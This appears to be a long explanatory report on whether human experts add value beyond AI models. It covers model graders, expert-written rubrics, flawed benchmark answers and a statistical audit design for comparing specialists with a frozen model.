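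With this method, graders give credit for qualities that nobody thought to put on a checklist, but also for qualities that may matter less. The 2025 paper found that Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly good at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy. Claude ranked higher, with graders preferring its work or calling a tie in 47.6% of comparisons.

Two experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and a model grader agreed with experts on 66%, so the model grader predicted an expert's opinion nearly as well as a second expert did. Because experts often disagreed about which piece of work was better, a model's win on any one task is less reliable than its average result across tasks.

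OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4's work matched or beat a professional's in 83% of comparisons. These comparisons don't test whether the professional's corrections would improve the model's work, and the task files give the professional little chance to use information the model lacks.

### Near-experts and deep experts

Companies pay raters more for rarer knowledge, so they need to know how closely a rater's expertise has to match the question. A computer scientist can judge an answer about databases, but someone who has spent three years working on the exact problem might judge it differently.

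Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested this on long research reports written by AI systems. The near-experts were four computer scientists who picked questions close to their fields from an existing list. The deep experts were the same four and a mathematician, who each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. A model also scored the reports, and the researchers measured how often it agreed with each person about which of two reports was better or whether they were tied.

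Hwang and colleagues' best-known figure is for relevance, the share of a report's paragraphs that address the question. The model grader agreed with near-experts on 43.3% of relevance comparisons and with deep experts on 54.7%. Yet the researchers also conclude that the model grader matches near-experts better. Their full results reconcile the two findings.

| Quality judged | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Correlation, near-experts | Correlation, deep experts |
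|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Whether citations support the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Whether claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Average of all four | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Overall, the model grader matched near-experts better than it matched deep experts. Its correlation with near-experts was higher on every row, including relevance. Only the raw agreement on relevance was clearly higher with deep experts, and that figure counts it as a match when the expert and the grader both rate two reports as equal. If deep experts more often found two reports equally relevant and the grader did too, agreement would rise even if the grader were no better at ranking reports.

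The samples are also small. The 43.3% is 26 of 60 comparisons and the 54.7% is 41 of 75, so the gap could easily be chance. The overall gap in the other direction, 40 of 60 against 44 of 75, could easily be chance too. The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI systems had changed. The study is suggestive about deep expertise, but its evidence is too weak for a company to base its pay scales on.

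In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues returned to 151 passages where a person's relevance judgment had differed from the model grader's, and showed that person the grader's reasoning when it was available. Near-experts and deep experts stuck to their own judgment about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. But near-experts more often accepted the grader's judgment, while deep experts more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. Deep experts may know a topic well enough to see that both readings are defensible, whereas near-experts may accept a convincing explanation, which is useful if the explanation is right and over-reliance if it isn't.

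People and the model grader differed more clearly when checking citations. Fifteen researchers in AI and language technology checked 80 claims against their cited sources, and agreed with the grader 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the grader accepted a claim that the researcher thought the sources didn't fully support. A company that relied on the model grader alone would therefore probably reward too many loosely supported claims, and careful human checking would counteract that.

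### How well a model can stand in for doctors

Medical studies have compared model graders with larger groups of doctors. Yang and colleagues summarise OpenAI's own check of HealthBench, which covered 60,896 judgments about whether a response met a criterion. The model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors at least as well as the average doctor in five of seven areas, and it never ranked in the bottom third.

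For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six doctors $25 an hour, a fraction of the average pay Mercor claims, to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions. On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. The doctors agreed less about whether an answer had warned patients of the risks, so there is no stable human standard for a model grader to match on that question.

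The doctors' agreement on correctness, on a scale from chance (0) to perfect (1), was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.90 for single sentences. Their agreement on relevance was lower for sentences, at about 0.3 compared with 0.71 for whole answers, presumably because a sentence's relevance depends on the text around it. A company could therefore get more consistent judgments from the same doctors by asking about correctness one sentence at a time and about relevance once per answer.

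High agreement can still hide missed errors. If 95 sentences in 100 are correct, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and miss every error. A hospital or AI company therefore needs to know how the model grader does on the five incorrect sentences. Bologna and colleagues also cite a study of dietetics and mental health in which models and experts agreed much less often.

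Models did worse when they had to supply the expert's label themselves. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the written guidelines that specialists had followed when labelling texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The ordinary models matched the specialists' labels 64–69% of the time on average. Their best score was 86.5% on one set of legal texts but only 47.5% on another. Asking a model to reason step by step usually lowered its score. Models did better when several of them discussed a case, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when it was wrong. These models are now old, so the percentages are little guide to how models perform in late 2026. The gap between the two sets of legal texts is still a reason not to trust a model on one kind of legal work because it did well on another.

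### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

All these studies treat some expert's verdict as the reference answer, but that verdict can be wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected about 2,500 very hard questions, mostly from academics and people with advanced degrees. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers later ran their own review and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of answers in biology, chemistry and health.

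One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting a tiny fraction of a second, and theory suggests it wouldn't be a gas. FutureHouse also pointed out that reviewers didn't have to fully check an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The way the organisers chose questions probably increased the share with wrong answers. They accepted a question only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a model will nearly always be marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers. A model that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly will fail 190 of them, along with all 50 faulty ones. The exam then has 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong answers, even though the experts were right 95% of the time.

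Any company that pays experts for questions that stump its model takes the same risk. It needs a second expert to solve each question without seeing the first expert's answer, which costs much more than a quick review. The exam's makers have since issued a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

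Expert-written rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks from one test because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. They work for Handshake AI, which supplies experts to AI companies, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

### Who should write the rubric

A model can write a rubric in seconds, so an expert's rubric is worth paying for only if it is better. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Judges picked the same answer as people 27 percentage points more often when they used human-written rubrics than when they used model-written ones.

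The gap would be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose pairs in which the worse answer looked impressive, such as by being longer or better formatted. Many of the criteria the models missed also didn't need a specialist. Often a person could help the judges just by thinking carefully about what someone wanted. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks, and an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon.

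Later methods have improved model-written rubrics, but they still don't match experts' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics for each task, look for gaps, and remove criteria that a weak model met more often than a strong one. They then used these rubrics and experts' rubrics to rank the same eight answers. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They recommend that experts review and improve model-written rubrics instead of writing their own from scratch.

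But agreement with an expert's rubric is a good sign only if the rubric is good. Hwang and colleagues showed their five experts three rubrics for each question and asked which was best. Rubrics that a model compiled from several research reports won 70% of their comparisons, while those a model wrote from memory won 40% and those written by people won 28%. The experts mainly judged how much of the important content a rubric covered, which favours a list compiled from many sources.

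The best test is to train copies of the same model with different rubrics and compare how much each improves. Gunjal and colleagues did this with a small open-weight model and HealthBench questions. They then used the doctors' rubrics to score every version on 1,000 other questions.

| How they trained the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rewards from a model's overall rating | 23.9% |
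| Rewards from a model's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rewards from model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Rewards from doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rewards from model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Learning from experts' criteria worked much better than imitating their answers, which was the least effective method. This fits the results on HealthBench Professional, where doctors' own answers did not fully meet the standards they set.

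Doctors' rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, even though the final test used doctors' rubrics and should have favoured them. Expert input still mattered, because the model-written rubrics did about four points worse without the reference answers, but it didn't have to be a rubric. A doctor can probably write or approve one good answer more quickly than write a rubric, and that answer may be enough for a model to write the criteria. In a separate comparison on slightly more training questions, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, so a better rubric writer may need less help.

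Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), models combined several of their own attempts at a question into one answer and derived a rubric from it. Training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on doctors' rubrics for two of the three models tested. Yang and colleagues grouped HealthBench criteria by the principle behind them, such as not inventing laboratory results, and had experts refine the groups into 29 general rules. A model then selected the relevant rules for each new question. Training on these rules worked better than training on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and was competitive with training on the doctors' original criteria. Once doctors have supplied the principles behind such rules, a company can apply them to thousands of questions without paying for a new rubric for each one.

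Few controlled comparisons of this kind are public. None of these three experiments trained a model on rubrics written by educated people without medical training, so we can't separate what doctors know from what any careful person would notice. The models trained were also mostly small. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, much more capable models wrote the rubrics, so the small model may only have been picking up abilities the larger models already had. A company training the best model available has no better model to write its rubrics, so experts could help much more there. The companies that could test this have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

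*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is a rare account of how a company decides where to use its experts. Thomson Reuters improved an open-weight model for legal, tax and news work, and assigned its specialists to subjects that the existing training data covered thinly. The project cost about $40 million, including the experts' pay. The finished model averaged 78.4% on legal tests, compared with 73.3% for the original model. The gain also came from new training methods and other data, so it doesn't show how much the specialists contributed.

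## How to test whether an expert adds value

To learn what its specialists add to a current model, a hospital or company has to test both on its own cases, because existing studies cover other specialists and older models. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose such an audit for hospitals in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. They know of no published audit that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed version of a language model on a hospital's own cases. A law firm, manufacturer or AI company could follow much the same steps.

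### Start with the strongest realistic model

In a fair baseline, the model has a good prompt, the tools it would have in actual use, and whatever information the expert will have that could be written down.

A weak prompt can reverse the result of a comparison between people and a model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of long answers, one of which contained planted factual errors. It picked the better answer 63% of the time with a short prompt and 78% with a longer one that also had it write its own answer first. Adding web search to the longer prompt raised the score to about 80%. Human raters without specialist training scored 76.8%, excluding ties, well above the model with the short prompt but slightly below it with the longer one.

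A model may also answer the same question differently each time. If the organisation could run the model ten times per case in practice, the baseline should be the most common of the ten answers. Repeated runs reduce noise in the comparison, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how much. The organisation should then freeze the model version, prompt and tools until the test is over.

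### Choose cases and reference answers

The cases should be a random sample of ordinary work. A sample of cases that are hard for the model would exaggerate how often the expert helps.

The reference answers should come from a source independent of both the expert and the model, ideally a laboratory result, a later scan or a sales figure. If only people can supply the answers, those people should take no other part in the test and should finish before it starts.

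Labels made by experts can make other experts look more accurate than they are. If a panel of specialists gets 5% of the reference answers wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, while an expert who had the same training and made the same mistakes would score 100%. In a 1,000-case test, she would seem to correct 50 of the model's answers that were in fact right.

The organisation can estimate how many labels are wrong by having someone recheck a sample. *TamilEOT* (2026), a project on detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimated that 97.1% of its labels were right. A model that scored much higher would have to be matching some of the labellers' mistakes. Three of the 197 human judgments behind the estimate were also wrong. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for cases where the labellers agreed strongly and cases where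 they didn't. An expert whose advantage appears only on the disputed cases may just share the labellers' opinions.

### Record both answers separately

The expert should record her answer and her confidence in it before she sees the model's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who received wrong advice from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. The model should also answer without access to hers, because the model in the trial by Everett and colleagues often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it was given them.

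The organisation can then sort the cases by who was right. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician could correct at most 60 of the model's 75 errors. Choosing between their answers cannot fix the other 15, so this approach can reach at most 98.5% accuracy. When the two disagree, the model is right more often (80 cases to 60), so always siding with the clinician would lower accuracy. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a second clinician, who would have to choose correctly in more than 57% of them to beat the model alone.

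They would also reject this pair, because it has 15 shared errors. Chance would produce about seven, and their suggested limit is 1.2 times the number expected by chance. That limit seems too strict for deciding whether the clinician adds value, since she is right about four-fifths of the cases the model gets wrong. By their calculation, even a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size.

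Having the expert and the model answer separately shows what the expert could add. If she will see the model's answer in practice, the organisation also needs to test her with that answer in view, to find out how much of that value she still adds.

### Fit the combining rule on other cases

A combining rule, such as a regression that weighs the model's confidence against the expert's, turns their two answers into one. The organisation should fit the rule on one set of cases and score it on another, because a rule can look good on the cases it was fitted to just by matching their quirks. Zöller and colleagues pooled diagnoses from doctors and models. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases and scored them on the rest, then repeated this with different splits.

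Guo and colleagues recommend fitting two rules, one that uses only the model's predictions and one that also uses the expert's. Each rule chooses the best action for each case, and the difference in average payoff is the value of the expert's information. Without this comparison, the expert could get credit for merely recalibrating the model's predictions, as the radiologists in Shah and colleagues' study probably did.

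Scoring the expert alone can't show whether her opinion adds value to the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Based on either one's flag alone, a patient's chance of disease is only about 7%. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, it is about 83%. A hospital that treats patients only above 50% would never act on the doctor's opinion alone, but once the AI had flagged a patient, her opinion could decide whether to treat.

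An organisation with old records can first run the pair-swapping test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency doctors, matching cases by the model's prediction. An expert must pass this test to add value, but passing doesn't guarantee any gain in practice.

### Count the changed cases

Suppose the model alone gets 880 of 1,000 scoring cases right. The combined rule corrects 40 of the model's errors but gets 20 cases wrong that the model had right. Accuracy rises from 88% to 90%.

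McNemar's test checks whether a gain like this could be luck. It ignores the 940 cases whose result didn't change, because they can't show which method is better. If the expert's judgment added nothing, each of the 60 changed cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, would then occur in about one test in 75 (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the expert probably helps, but the organisation can't yet be sure how much.

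To plan the test, let d be the share of cases that change and g the gain. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, comes to

cases needed = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g².

The table assumes that the expert always fixes a third of the model's errors and makes one right answer wrong for every two errors she fixes.

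| Model alone | Fixed per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 | Gain in points | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.0% | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 1,170 |
| 94.0% | 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 2,350 |
| 97.0% | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 4,700 |
| 98.8% | 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 11,800 |

Every row needs about 70 changed cases. As the model improves, changed cases become rarer, so the organisation has to review more cases to find enough. The test needs fewer changed cases when the expert's changes are more one-sided. With three fixes for every break, about 30 are enough, according to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models are fair.

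A gain of a given size is easier to detect when fewer cases change, because fewer corrections are offset by new errors. For this reason, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a 3.0-point gain from one method as stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another. With a better model, though, the gain usually shrinks along with the number of changed cases.

Nobody knows in advance how many cases will change. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how researchers can adjust the sample size partway through by counting the changed cases without looking at which side they favour. But stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false positive more likely.

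The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one doctor made 35 of the 40 fixes, the result is little evidence of what her colleagues would add. Baek and colleagues dealt with this in their stock-ordering experiment by resampling the participants, which shows how much the result depends on who took part. Kotawala found a similar problem with questions. A leaderboard with 12,032 questions had too little data to reliably separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models, and the number rose to six when he accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject.

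### Try a second model and a non-expert

Any second opinion might have produced the same gain. To check, the organisation should fit the same kind of rule with another company's model in the expert's place, and again with a careful person who lacks the expert's training but has the same time, tools and information.

If either produces the same gain, the gain doesn't come from expertise. Suppose the results are:

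| Added to the model | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy | p-value against the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40 | 20 | 90.0% | 0.01 |
| Second model | 26 | 14 | 89.2% | 0.08 |
| Non-expert | 24 | 16 | 88.8% | 0.27 |

The organisation has to compare the expert's rule directly with the second model's. The fact that only her result is significant does not show that only she helps. If the two rules differ in 50 cases, and hers is right in 29 and the second model's in 21, the p-value is about 0.3. The results would then show that the expert improves on one model, but not that she is better than a second model.

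The organisation should also test whether a rule that combines both models' answers improves when the expert's answers are added. The expert and the second model might fix the same number of errors but on different cases, and the expert would then still add something.

Using a second model instead of an expert is cheap to test. Josef Chen (2026) spent about $270 on the experiments reported in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which used up to 67 models. A second model often adds little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. On one mix of questions, a perfect method of choosing among 15 models would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best of four real methods achieved only about 9% of that gain, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

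*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. Their nine votes are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

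A person may help because people and models make different mistakes, and comparing the expert with a non-expert shows how much of the gain comes from that. In Zöller and colleagues' study, groups that combined models with medical students beat both individual doctors and groups of doctors. The models were from around 2024, but the result is a good reason not to assume that only a qualified doctor can add a useful human opinion.

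### Separate access from skill

An expert may beat both controls because she has more information, rather than because of her training. To find out, the organisation can have her judge some cases using only the file the model gets, and in other cases give the model her notes. She should not judge the same case twice unless she has had enough time to forget it.

If the expert's gain falls from 2.0 points to 0.3 when she sees only the file, most of the gain came from her access to information outside it. If the model alone also reaches 89.8% when it has her notes, the organisation needs someone to collect the facts, but not to make the judgment. It should also test notes from a non-expert, because knowing what to look for may take training.

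If the gain remains when the expert and the model have the same file, it comes from the expert's skill. Agarwal and colleagues ran only half of this test in their radiology experiment, because they never gave the AI the patient's history.

### Avoid unequal comparisons

Comparing the majority vote of several people with one run of a model mixes the effect of expertise with the benefit of averaging. If five specialists are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. That vote would beat a model that is right 80% of the time, even though the model is more accurate than each specialist. Zöller and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing one doctor in a group with a model and comparing the result with that of a doctors-only group of the same size.

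Old human scores can be as misleading as old models, as the dispute over ForecastBench showed. Reports also often omit the details needed to interpret a human score. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests of models that answer questions about images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for reports to state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's.

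Another mistake is to search the results for a group of cases in which the expert did well. If she adds nothing in any group, and the organisation checks 20 separate groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. *Qistas* therefore fixes its groups in advance and does not test any with fewer than 25 pairs. A promising group found later needs a test on new cases.

An expert who agrees with the model may be making the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish that the answer is right. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

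### When there is no outcome to check

When outcomes arrive late, the organisation can store both answers and score them once the outcomes are known, which measures real accuracy. By then the model may be obsolete, and the organisation can test the replacement on the same cases only if it hasn't learned the outcomes in training and can't look them up. Waiting also doesn't help if the decision affected the outcome, as the emergency doctors' admissions may have done.

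An organisation can test an expert quickly by planting errors in some cases, because it knows where they are. This can show which kinds of error the expert catches that the model misses, but not how common such errors are in real work or whether the expert would catch errors that nobody thought to plant. The test also needs unaltered cases, since someone who objects to everything would find every planted error.

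For open-ended work such as legal advice, the organisation may need a panel of experts to judge answers without knowing who wrote them. Each expert should write down reasons before hearing the others, so that someone else can check the facts behind a verdict. A panel can show that an answer survives informed criticism, but its members may share blind spots. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, simulated three-person committees from the separate judgments of medical novices reading lung scans. The committees beat the average individual but did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been unrelated. The researchers expect qualified professionals to share blind spots too, because of their common training.

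A model grader can score far more answers than a panel, but someone has to check the grader first. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that uses at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the rest. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. In *LEXam* (2025), a combined model grader for law exams passed against all three legal experts on 50 answers, without the cost allowance. This is evidence that the grader can stand in for one of those experts, though the test doesn't check whether the experts were right.

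An imperfect grader also distorts the gain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct its scores with

true accuracy = (raw score + s₀ − 1) / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)

where s₁ is the share of right answers the grader accepts and s₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. With s₁ at 0.9 and s₀ at 0.7, the model's true 88% would appear as 82.8% and the combined rule's 90% as 84.0%. The grader would shrink a two-point gain to 1.2 points.

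To estimate s₁ and s₀, people have to label a sample of answers, possibly a large one. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points, and that is still much too wide to detect a two-point gain. The organisation should also estimate the rates separately for each source, in case the grader is more lenient with text written by a model.

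Formal verification gives the firmest answer where it is available. A proof checker can establish that a proof follows from its assumptions, or that a program meets a formal specification, whoever wrote it, but not that the specification describes what people wanted. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) examined 1,495 incorrect specifications written by language models and found that 82% ran without an error. A test of experts in this kind of work should therefore focus on whether they notice a wrong specification, since a computer can check the rest.

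### Price the corrections and repeat the test

Suppose the expert earns $100 an hour and spends six minutes on each case, so judging 1,000 cases costs $10,000. She fixed 40 errors and caused 20, so each net correction costs $500. With the 98.8% model in the table, each net correction would cost $5,000. Confidence routing could lower this cost. If she saw only the 200 cases on which the model was least confident, and still made 15 of the 20 net corrections, each would cost about $133.

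The organisation can compare that price with the cost of an error. If some errors are much worse than others, it should weight them by severity before subtracting new errors from fixes, because 20 serious new errors could outweigh 40 trivial fixes. If it cares only about actions, it can use boundary regret, which gives no credit for a correction that leaves the action unchanged.

Amoei and colleagues call for a new audit after any material change to the model. The new model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the expert is still worth paying, because the correlation between the model's errors and the expert's may also have changed. Much of the new audit takes little work, since the organisation can run the new model on the stored cases and refit the rule with the expert answers it already has.

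A workable policy is to repeat the test whenever the model, prompt, tools or inputs change. If a net correction clearly costs more than an error, the organisation can stop paying for routine expert judgments. If the result is unclear, it needs a larger test on new cases. Stored cases also become less useful as the work changes or as their answers enter the models' training data. The organisation should therefore keep paying experts to judge a small random sample of new cases, even after it stops using them for the rest.
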